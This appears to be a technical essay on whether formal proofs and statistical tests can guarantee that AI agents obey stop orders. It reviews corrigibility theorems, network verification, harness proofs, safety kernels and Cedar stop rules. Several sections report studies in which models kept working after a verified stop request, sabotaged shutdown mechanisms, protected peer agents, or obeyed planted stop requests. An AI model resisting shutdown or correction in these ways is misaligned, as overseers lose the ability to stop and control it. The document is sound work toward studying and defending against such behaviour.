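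Even that limit assumes ideal weights and an impact utility of either 0 or −1. With the example's weights, γ must be below 1/41. If the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, no choice of weights allows a γ above 1/92. Nayebi posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it that November, and the February 2026 version still has this condition.

The proof in the extended version gives a higher limit of 1/3. It raises one weight at a time to enlarge one margin, but omits the increases in other weights needed to keep the order. For larger discount factors, the proposed fix is to clip the rewards. But if clipping keeps every round's reward between −*R* and *R*, no margin can exceed 2*R*, while ε₀ becomes 2*R*γ/(1 − γ), so the condition still fails whenever γ is 1/2 or more.

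Reinforcement learning typically uses discount factors (γ) such as 0.99. An agent with γ below 1/11 values a reward two rounds away at less than 1% of its full value. Such an agent has little reason to resist a shutdown, because the rewards it would lose are in the future.

The restriction also hides a problem with the utilities. An agent that waits earns the deference reward every round, but once it is turned off it makes no more requests and presumably earns no more of that reward. Take the example's weights, six rounds, a γ of 0.99 and a task worth nothing either way. Suppose the supervisor will answer the first request with "off" but would approve all later ones. An agent that waits gets 7 in total. An agent that acts without waiting in the first round and asks permission from then on loses at most 15 in that round and earns about 34 in the other five. (Truthfulness doesn't favour waiting,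 so it can be left out.) The deference reward therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid being turned off. A designer could keep giving the reward after the agent obeys a shutdown, which is another form of Armstrong's compensation.

The bound on failures also weakens quickly as the number of rounds, T, grows. It contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, because a violation in a late round barely reduces the discounted total, so an agent can commit one and still be nearly optimal. The margins rule out γ = 0.1, and every value they permit makes the factor more than 16,105 for five rounds and more than 2.59 billion for ten. To keep the chance of failure over five rounds below 1%, the combined error would have to be less than about one 1.6 millionth of what the margins allow.

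The theorem's other two claims are even weaker. One bounds a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the listed failures in *T* rounds, the probability that this measure exceeds a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For five rounds, the bound is above 0.9 at every level, so it rules out almost nothing.

The remaining claim is that the human benefits overall. It requires *g*, the lowest expected task reward in any safe history, to be at least *B*, the highest possible task reward. The two must therefore be equal, so every safe history must have the highest possible expected task reward. The permitted error is proportional to *g* − *B*, so it must be zero. Theorem 3 therefore does not support the paper's claim of a net benefit despite learning errors.

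The theorems cover sub-agents because starting one is defined as copying the five utilities into it, which gives it the same motives as its parent. This definition doesn't cover a nightly job in the cloud, which has no utilities.

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | Obligations it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | The override works; nothing is irreversible; exploration never ends | In the limit, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa don't learn to avoid interruptions | Access; response assumed |
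| El Mhamdi and colleagues | The override works; agents see one another's actions or an interruption signal | Interruptions don't change how each agent updates its estimates | Access; response assumed |
| Indifference method | The agent maximises the corrected utility | It gains nothing by changing the chance of a stop | Access, but not upkeep of the button |
| Thornley | Innocuous-looking conditions on preferences | Agents that meet them often interfere with the button | Access, as an obstacle |
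| Carey and Everitt | Obedience, vigilance and caution | The human benefits on average | Response and a weak safe rest, both assumed |
| Nayebi, Theorem 1 | One round; an exact optimiser; a working switch | The agent waits for permission and tells the truth | Access; response and permanence assumed |
| Nayebi, Theorem 3 | γ below 1/11; tiny errors; sub-agents inherit the utilities | A bound on failures over several rounds | Access; response, permanence and part of reach assumed |

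### From an ideal optimiser to a trained model

Most of these theorems describe an agent by what it maximises. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on a reward they chose, but nobody can tell from the trained model which quantity, if any, it maximises in other situations.

Nayebi's theorems with error terms are meant to bridge this gap. The abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, but Theorems 2 and 3 require a bound on the largest error over all histories. If an estimate is wrong by 10 in one history out of a million, possibly the one in which somebody orders a stop, and exact in the others, its mean-squared error is only 0.0001 but its largest error is 10.

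Assuming a small error in choosing actions is even stronger. The error is relative to the true utilities, so a small one means that the trained agent already comes close to the best possible score on the goals its designers intended. The conclusion then follows almost immediately. In the one-round game, an agent that acts without permission with probability *p* loses at least *p* times the first margin, so *p* can't be large if the total loss is small. To apply the theorem, a developer would have to know how far the agent falls short of a perfect one, which is about as hard as knowing how often it disobeys.

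Nayebi says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and names methods for learning the five utilities as the next step. An earlier version of the paper suggested measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to the token that ends its output. That would measure how readily the model stops writing, but not whether the harness cancels the calls the model has requested.

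To depend less on the agent being an optimiser, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* proposes transforming a reward so that training consistently reinforces corrigible behaviour, whether or not the resulting model pursues goals. This may well produce models that obey more often, but consistent reinforcement is still a property of the reward, which can affect the model only in the situations that come up in training.

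## Can a trained model be proved to obey a stop order, and does the proof survive learning?

Once training ends, a network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it. Neural-network verification is the attempt to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region, including inputs that nobody has tried. If this worked for large language models, developers could prove that the model itself obeys a stop order, instead of relying on the harness to enforce it.

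### Bounds and splitting

A verification tool takes the network's weights, a region of inputs and a property the outputs must satisfy. It calculates the range of values each neuron can take for inputs in that region, using each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's. If the property allows every value in the final range, the tool has proved that the property holds for every input in the region.

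Take a toy network that decides whether an agent stops. A stop order is always present, and the only input, *x*, records progress through the task, from −1 (just begun) to 1 (almost finished). The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which replace negative values with zero:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

The output is a score, *z* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the agent stops if *z* is positive. The property to prove is that *z* > 0 for every *x* from −1 to 1.

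Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the tool calculates that *z* lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative values, so the tool can't conclude anything. The two neurons are never positive together, so *z* never actually falls below 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because the tool treats the neurons' ranges as independent.

Splitting the region at *x* = 0 solves the problem. For *x* from 0 to 1, *h*₂ is zero and *h*₁ is at most 1, so *z* is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, with the roles of the two neurons swapped. If either half had still been inconclusive, the tool would have split it again.

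Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and max(0, −*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These two straight lines add up to 1 for every *x*, so *z* is at least 0.5 over the whole region. In deeper networks, each line overestimates a little and the errors build up, so tools usually need both linear bounds and splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the latest annual competition for these tools, combines the two, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

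### How large a network?

A neuron that might be on or off creates two cases, so *n* such neurons can create 2ⁿ. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. Checking whether a given input violates the property is quick, but every known method for proving that no such input exists can take exponential time. Still, the problem is decidable, so a computer could always find the answer in principle, and many practical cases are far easier than the worst one.

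Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks were still among the 2026 competition's benchmarks, alongside much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
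| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organisers set these problems, and the tools did not necessarily prove all of them. A problem's difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. The image generators are large, but the tools only have to cover ranges for five numbers. In the easiest VGG16 problems, only one pixel varies.

The vision transformers are the most relevant to language models, which use the same basic architecture. They are deliberately small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. The property to be proved is that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight language model with 27 billion parameters, is about 355,000 times as large as the larger of the two transformers and about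 200 times as large as VGG16.

Anyone who relies on a proof must also trust the tool that produced it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Some disagreements between tools come from rounding, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real networks don't use. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which an alleged violation that depends on a rounding tolerance can't overturn another tool's proof. The team behind Vibecheck, which took second place, built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so trusting its proofs means trusting code that an AI agent largely wrote.

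### What does it mean to obey?

Even with faster tools, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. For an image classifier, the region can be every picture within 1/255 of a given one. For a stop order, it would have to be every context that contains a genuine stop order, and researchers have no agreed formal definition of that. People can order a stop in endlessly many ways, some without the word "stop", such as "The current task has been cancelled by the requesting team". Whether an order is genuine depends on who sent it, and the same sentence could come from the operator or from a spreadsheet that the agent opens.

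The competition's sentence classifier takes 30 numbers as input, so the region to verify can be a box, meaning a range for each number. This makes the problem precise, but a box can include points that no sentence produces and leave out an obvious paraphrase.

A designer could do better by having the harness check the order's digital signature and then insert a reserved token that nothing else can produce. The region would be every context containing that token, and the property would be that the model's next output is the stop action. This is a proper formal claim, but the region is far too large for current tools, with nearly 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ members at the context size assumed earlier. The design also moves the decision about whether an order is genuine from the model to the harness.

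One correct reply doesn't guarantee that the model will stay stopped either. The model could reply that it is stopping and then request a payment the next time the harness runs it. If the reserved token stays in the context, each later round also starts inside the region, so the proof about one reply covers every round by induction. But many harnesses summarise or delete old text when the context gets long, and if this removes the token, the proof no longer applies.

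Models also usually choose their output at random from calculated probabilities, so the claim to be proved may have to be about a probability. Suppose that after a stop order, a model has a 0.1% chance in each round of doing something other than stopping, independently of other rounds, and the harness keeps running it. Over 500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 39%.

### Certificates for a sample of inputs

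Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by what they cover. An empirical guarantee covers only tested inputs, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every case. They claim that no method applied to the model itself provides a universal guarantee. The toy network is a small counterexample, because its proof covers every input in the region and relies only on the weights. For large language models, though, distributional guarantees are currently the strongest available.

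BEAVER (2025) calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on how often a language model's output satisfies a rule. The rule must be prefix-closed, meaning that, as with a safety property, no later text can repair a violation. The method therefore works for "the output contains no tool call" but not for "the output eventually contains the stop action", which is a liveness property.

For example, suppose a model has just received a stop order. With probability 97% it outputs the stop action and nothing else, with probability 1% it begins a tool call, and with probability 2% it begins some other text. The first case satisfies the no-call rule, the second breaks it, and the third is undecided, so the probability of satisfying the rule is bounded between 97% and 99%. Computing the probabilities of what follows the undecided text narrows this range. These bounds have no sampling error, but they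 apply only to that prompt, and a claim about other prompts still needs a distribution over them.

C³LLM (2026) estimates the risk of a harmful response in multi-turn conversations. Moon and Varshney report that it uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to calculate a range for an unknown failure rate from the number of failures in a sample.

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 contexts independently from some distribution, adds a stop order to each, and the model stops every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

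*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

A failure rate above 0.1% would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is a 95% upper bound. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 0.12%. If operators issue 10,000 stop orders a day, a failure rate at the 0.1% bound would still mean about ten failures a day.

The bound holds only for the distribution the developer sampled. If the contexts came from short coding tasks, the bound doesn't cover week-long projects or contexts an attacker chose. It also requires independent trials, but shutdown tests often reuse the same tasks.

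### What shutdown tests find

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by cutting recordings of agent work at sampled points, inserting a stop request, and checking whether the model's next response was to stop. The harness included instructions for identifying the model's trusted operator and let the model stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check. The recordings came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions. Each dataset supplied 50 tasks or sessions, which were tested with six wordings of the request at ten positions. This gave 3,000 tests per model on each dataset, and 63,000 across all models and datasets.

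Biyani and colleagues had also run the two benchmarks without the signature check, using one position per task and wording. In a third experiment, again without the check, they hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read, and counted it as a failure if the agent obeyed.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
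|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

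The first four columns of figures give the share of responses in which the model failed to stop. Without a signature check, Qwen and Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request but often ignored a real one, while Gemini usually obeyed both. A model that can't tell where a request comes from has to either obey some planted requests or ignore some real ones, which is an example of the specification problem.

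The signature check helped a lot, but some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still kept working. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the harness had reported a valid signature. Some models said they continued because their work was unfinished. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

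The results also show why a certificate for one distribution provides little evidence about another. Qwen's failure rate was thirteen times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. Within Terminal-Bench, it fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end.

Four models had no failures in 3,000 tests on SWE-chat, like the model in the worked case. But the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to them, because the tests came from only 50 sessions, 60 from each. If only the sessions are independent, the sample size is 50, and the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their intervals, but resampling can't produce a failure from data that contains none. Their interval for Grok on SWE-bench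 without the signature check is therefore 0.0% to 0.0%, even though the true failure rate could be higher.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other language models rated, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts with a stop request averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real deployment transcripts averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real use to these raters.

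*ShutdownMod* measures whether models obey a stop request after it arrives. The models could not prevent the request, and the harness blocked any commands they issued after it. Choosing the stop action also doesn't show that a real process would end and not restart.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, models were less likely to follow that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

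*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), by Knecht and colleagues, reports that agents often interfered with another agent's shutdown. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents only had to explore their environment and had no task that a shutdown would have interrupted. Interference rose when there were more agents and when the shutdown seemed more final. It fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and it fell considerably when shutdown was presented as routine.

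Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference, which seems to conflict with the finding that unfinished tasks cause resistance. The results probably differ because the shutdowns threatened different things. In the work of Schlatter et al., a shutdown would have kept the model from finishing its task. In the multi-agent study, the unrelated task gave agents something else to do, and interference rose again when carrying out the task triggered the shutdown. None of these rates estimates how often agents will resist a shutdown in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the situations, but they do show that obedience depends on details that a specification could easily leave out.

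### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies only to particular weights, so after further training it is still correct for the old weights but doesn't cover the new ones. If training changes the toy network's two output weights from −1 to −1.6, the score becomes 1.5 − 1.6|*x*|, which is −0.1 at both ends of the region. The agent then ignores a stop order when its task has just begun or is almost finished.

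Small updates may be harmless because the old proof had some room to spare. If only the two output weights change, the property survives as long as neither falls to −1.5 or below. If each of the network's five numbers (two input weights, two output weights and the constant 1.5) can move by up to δ, the lowest possible score is

*z* = (1.5 − δ) − (1 + δ)²,

which is positive for δ up to about 0.158. So a proof can cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs, and Ladner and colleagues mention one competing tool, NNV, whose latest version handles such weight changes. The difficulty is scale. Letting three more numbers vary cut the permitted change by about two-thirds, and an update to a language model can alter billions.

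Another approach is to compare the old network with the new one. If a tool proves that their scores differ by at most 0.4 throughout the region, and the old score is always at least 0.5 there, then the new score is at least 0.1. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks in one property, as this comparison requires.

A tool can also reuse the way it divided the problem. If the output weights change to −1.2, splitting at *x* = 0 still works and gives a bound of 0.3 in each half. The tool has to repeat the calculations but not the search for a good place to split. Shubham Ugare and colleagues used this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) to check modified networks faster.

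Statistical certificates have the same weakness. Three thousand successful trials of last month's model are only indirect evidence about this month's, and a company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the developer has changed it. An agent that learns after every task would need a new proof or a new round of trials each time, though the harness could keep using the old weights until the new ones pass. If a proof about the harness assumes nothing about the model's behavior, it doesn't need repeating when the weights change.

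### When only the context changes

An agent's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Many agents save notes between sessions or search documents while they work, and this text becomes part of the model's input. A note such as "stop requests during the migration are drills" could lead an agent to ignore a real order.

Context can greatly change a model's behavior. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced decisions about their own shutdown, with or without information about another AI agent. Adding that information, without any retraining, raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are older models, and at least one of the four complied fully, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

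A proof that covers every possible context would also cover every note and document. A statistical certificate covers them only if the sample included similar ones, which is hard to ensure when the agent has a memory. The agent writes notes that it will read later, so its actions gradually change the distribution of its inputs. After a year, it may be working in contexts that were rare in the developer's 3,000 trials. Clearing the memory regularly would limit this drift, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned.

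### An agent that approves its successors

A capable agent might write its own replacement and could follow a rule of adopting one only after proving it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose the agent reasons in a mathematical theory *T* and takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, but it knows that *T* will have proved each of the successor's actions safe. To approve the successor, it must be able to infer that an action is safe from the fact that *T* proves it safe. This inference is written □φ → φ, where φ means "this action is safe" and □φ means "*T* proves φ".

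That looks harmless, since the agent already trusts *T*. But Löb's theorem shows that *T* can prove □φ → φ only if *T* also proves φ itself. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. Add ¬φ to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves ¬□φ, the statement that *T* does not prove φ.
3. If *T* does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to *T* creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
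4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So adding ¬φ does create a contradiction, which means that *T* proves φ.

The agent therefore can't endorse its successor's future proofs in general, only the conclusions it could already prove itself. It can get around this by giving the successor a weaker theory, which its own theory can prove trustworthy. But the successor then has to give its own replacement an even weaker theory, so a designer who starts with a hundred levels of theory has none left after a hundred generations.

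The obstacle is less serious for a stop order than for an agent's judgment in general. Once a successor exists, its weights are known, and checking that it stops for every context in a finite region takes a finite calculation. The agent, or anyone else, could in principle prove this with the methods used on the toy network, without assuming anything about how the successor reasons. Löb's theorem is a problem only when the agent has to approve decisions that nobody can examine yet, such as which replacement its successor will choose.

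A developer can avoid those decisions by having a fixed checker outside the agent examine and approve each new version before it runs. No version would then have to show that the next one's reasoning is sound. The developer still has to trust the checker's theory and ensure that no version of the agent can edit the checker.

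## Can the proof hold whatever the model does?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model obeys a stop order. A proof about the harness can avoid this problem by assuming only that the model returns an action of a permitted type. This is called the arbitrary-output assumption, or "havoc" in verification tools. The eight rules of the example harness already reflect this assumption, since they never limit which calls the model requests or when.

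### What the assumption gives and costs

In a verification tool, the programmer declares the model as a procedure with a return type but no body. The tool can't inspect what the procedure does, so it has to check the rest of the program for every value of that type. If the proof works for any file name, tool and arguments, it holds whether the model is careful, faulty or controlled by an attacker.

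The drawback is that the proof can't rely on the model behaving well. If a harness is safe only because its model cleans up when told to stop, the proof will fail, because it must also cover the case where the model doesn't clean up. Any clean-up the proof relies on therefore has to be done by ordinary code in the harness.

The assumption also doesn't help with harm from the content of a permitted action. Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness and non-manipulation for this reason. An agent allowed to write to its operator could use only permitted messages to talk the operator out of ordering a stop.

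### Shields

Reinforcement learning researchers were checking a learner's actions from outside before language-model agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a component that prevents a learner's decisions from violating a specification. An algorithm builds the shield from the specification and a simplified description of the environment, regardless of how the learner works inside. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

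That model can be hard to get, because an action that is harmless now may make harm unavoidable later. A shield that keeps a car from hitting a wall has to block acceleration well before the wall, at a distance that depends on the brakes and the road.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires less knowledge of the environment. Its shield assumes the worst case from a set of possible probabilities. If a manoeuvre has between a 1% and 3% chance of making the car slide, and the specified limit is 2%, the shield blocks it. The paper proves that the shield allows all safe policies and no others. Developers can estimate the probabilities by sampling, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

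Safe rest requires a description of the world, including the state of the road, but a stop rule needs much less. The harness only has to know the mode to decide whether to send a call.

### Two machines that receive the same actions

Moon and Varshney apply the arbitrary-output assumption to agent software by describing the harness as two machines. The abstract machine briefly describes what may cross the boundary between the agent and the world, while the concrete machine describes in detail how the harness works. In each step, a machine receives an action from the model, produces an event and moves to a new state. The event is either an outside effect, such as a file read, or a record that nothing happened, as when an action is rejected. Both machines must have a possible step for every action in every state.

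A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) determines which steps are acceptable, given the state before, the action, the event and the state after. For the example harness, the abstract machine could contain only the mode, and the policy could allow calls to go out only when the mode is "running". The concrete machine would also contain the ten slots and the five sub-agents.

One relation pairs abstract states with concrete states, and another pairs their events. The proof must establish three refinement conditions:

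1. The two starting states are a pair.
2. If two states are a pair and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action. The new states are again a pair, and so are the two events.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Somebody must also prove that the abstract machine satisfies its own policy for every sequence of actions. The soundness theorem then implies that every step of the concrete machine satisfies the concrete policy, whatever the model does.

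The proof is by induction. Any concrete run starts in a paired state, and the second condition gives a matching abstract step for each concrete step, so there is an abstract run with the same actions. The abstract policy holds throughout that run because it holds for every sequence, and the third condition carries it over to the concrete run.

If the programmer forgets the mode check in rule 2, the concrete machine can send a call in stopping mode. An abstract machine that sends only in running mode has no step to match this call, so the second condition fails and the tool rejects the proof.

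The theorem is about events in the description. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which the proof doesn't establish: every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the description as an event. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, it can send data out even though the theorem remains true. The trusted base also includes the policy, the two relations, the proof checker and the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action, but not the model itself.

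### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent as a graph of steps. Its interface has four action types. They proved that, for every sequence of these actions, the agent reads files only under one folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

They made four runs in all, using one workflow that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. A language model's mistakes in a specification are more dangerous than its mistakes in a proof, which are fairly harmless because Dafny rejects a proof that doesn't work.

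None of the three properties concerns a stop order. The step limit comes closest, but a harness can enforce a step limit and still ignore stop orders. The concrete machine also leaves out timing and concurrency, so it can't represent a deadline or a stop order that arrives between the check and the send.

Some of the formal statements guarantee less than they appear to. The file property requires the recorded path to start with the name of the permitted folder. If both are plain text, a path in a folder called "work-private" passes the test for "work". The proof also applies only to a version of PocketFlow's main loop written in Dafny and compiled to Python, so developers have to run that version to get the guarantee.

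### A proof about an empty list

A language model that writes a specification after reading the code may simply redescribe the code, and such a specification would rule nothing out. Moon and Varshney therefore compared two versions of their method. In one, the model couldn't see the code while it wrote the safety property, and in the other it could. Each specification then had to pass three quality gates:

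- Dafny can read it and check its types within 30 seconds.
- The proof fails if the inductive invariant is cut down to basic well-formedness and the supporting lemmas are emptied.
- The proof fails if a language model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

All the specifications passed, but in one run an important property was vacuous, meaning it was true only because it applied to nothing. The document-retrieval agent may read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. The model that couldn't see the code listed each document read as a tool call, so "every tool call is on the approved list" meant that every document the agent read was approved. The model that could see the code left the list of tool calls empty, because document reads aren't tool calls. The property was then true of the empty list, and nothing in the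 specification restricted which documents the agent read.

The gates missed this because they damage the proof and check that it breaks. Most of the proof was substantial and broke as it should, but the claim about tool calls needed almost no proof, so damaging the rest didn't reveal the problem. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list mentioned in a safety property can contain something.

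A stop property can be vacuous in the same way. "After a stop order, the harness sends nothing" is true in any description where no stop order ever arrives. A simple test is to have the tool try to prove that an approved call is never waiting while a stop order is in force. The proof should fail for the example harness, because a call can be waiting when the order arrives. If it succeeds, the description contains no case where a stop order has a call to block.

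### A kernel with a kill switch

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a separate program that must approve each consequential action before it takes effect. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which develops the kernel, and have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

The kernel runs as a separate process, so the agent can't rewrite it from inside its own program. The agent won't start without the kernel, and it must halt consequential actions if it can't reach the kernel for longer than a set time. Switching off the kernel is therefore another way to stop the agent, after that delay.

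Their code-level proof covers the circuit breaker, a part of the client that decides whether to contact the kernel after recent failures. The breaker is closed in normal operation, open after failures, and half-open while it tries a single test request. Its decision depends on this state, on whether a waiting period has passed, and on whether a test request is under way, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The verification tool Kani showed that the breaker lets a request through only in three situations:

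- the breaker is closed;
- it is open and the waiting period has passed;
- it is half-open and no test request is under way.

Together these make up eight of the twelve combinations, so the breaker refuses in the other four.

The production code calls the verified function directly, so there is no separate description that could stop matching the code. Dobrin and Chmiel also run all twelve combinations as an ordinary test, which is as conclusive as the proof for so small a function. But the proof covers only whether the client contacts the kernel, not whether the kernel then approves the action. It also assumes the clock and lock supply the right inputs.

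A second proof uses Z3, an automatic solver, on a simplified description of the gates. It shows that if a gate lets an action through while the fail-closed setting is on, the kernel has allowed the action and no communication error has occurred. This would also be true of a gate that never opened. To rule that out, Z3 must find a case where the gate opens with the setting on. The check Dobrin and Chmiel report shows only that the opposite, fail-open setting is possible. Their tests are more reassuring on this point, because the kernel approved some requests.

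In those tests, the kernel governed a copy of a self-modifying system, which was driven by an adversary built to escape. The kernel approved 296 harmless changes and refused all 704 attempts to change protected parts. Then the testers engaged the kill switch by setting the system's permitted autonomy to zero, and the kernel refused another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless. These 300 refusals are good evidence that the switch was connected and worked on those requests, but they are not a proof. Dobrin and Chmiel also caution that the run examined the kernel's decisions and did not confirm that approved changes persisted.

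A proof of the kill switch may well be feasible. If the kernel's decision were a separate function with the autonomy setting among its inputs, Kani could check that a setting of zero always leads to a refusal. Dobrin and Chmiel recommend this pattern for extending their proofs, and they list policy evaluation among the parts they have only tested.

Even if a proof shows that the kernel refuses to approve actions after a stop, the response bound might not be zero. The kernel issues approvals as signed tokens that expire. If the program that carries out an action accepts a token issued just before the stop, the bound is the token's remaining lifetime.

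### A stop rule in Cedar

A company can also keep its stop rule outside the program code. Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. An application sends Cedar a request that names a principal (whoever is asking), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain, Cedar allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If the harness puts its mode in the context, a stop rule takes two lines:

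```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context.mode == "running" };
```

Cutler and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar denies a request whenever any forbid rule evaluates to true. A permit rule added later therefore can't override the stop rule. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists further proofs, including proofs that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision and that Cedar always finishes evaluating them.

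The two-line rule has a flaw, though. Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. If the harness leaves the mode out of a request, the stop rule produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and a permit rule can let the request through. A safer version first checks that the mode is present:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context has mode && context.mode == "running" };
```

If the mode is missing, the condition now evaluates to false instead of causing an error, so the rule applies and Cedar denies the request. Cedar also has a validator, which checks the rules against a schema listing the fields a request contains. If the schema marks the mode as optional, the validator rejects the first version of the rule. If the schema marks it as required, the validator accepts that version, and the harness has to ensure that every request includes the mode.

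The Lean proofs are about Cedar in general. To check whether a particular set of rules respects the stop, an engineer can use Cedar's analyser, which translates the rules into formulas and has an automatic solver search all possible requests. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five analyses correct, assuming a correct solver and well-formed inputs. One of them checks whether a second set of rules allows everything the first allows.

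*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that engineers can write many requirements as Cedar policies themselves. Here the requirement is one rule that permits everything while the mode is running and nothing otherwise. If the analyser confirms that this rule allows every request the company's rules allow, then those rules allow nothing after a stop. In Torlak's benchmarks, a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, so the company could repeat the check after every rule change, including those written by an AI.

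If somebody leaves the condition out of the stop rule, the rule forbids every request in every mode. The agent then can't do anything, but the analyser still confirms that nothing gets through after a stop. A separate analysis can catch this mistake. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists "complete denials", where a set of rules denies all requests of some kind, among the problems its tool reports.

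AWS also gives an example of a forbid rule that blocks too much. The developers of an imaginary photo-sharing service rewrite its rules and add one that forbids access to private files. The analyser shows that owners can no longer see their own private photos, because no permit can override the new rule. A stop rule would likewise block the refund that repairs a half-finished transfer. The designer would have to write refunds into the rule as an exception, and could then use the analyser to check that they are the only exception.

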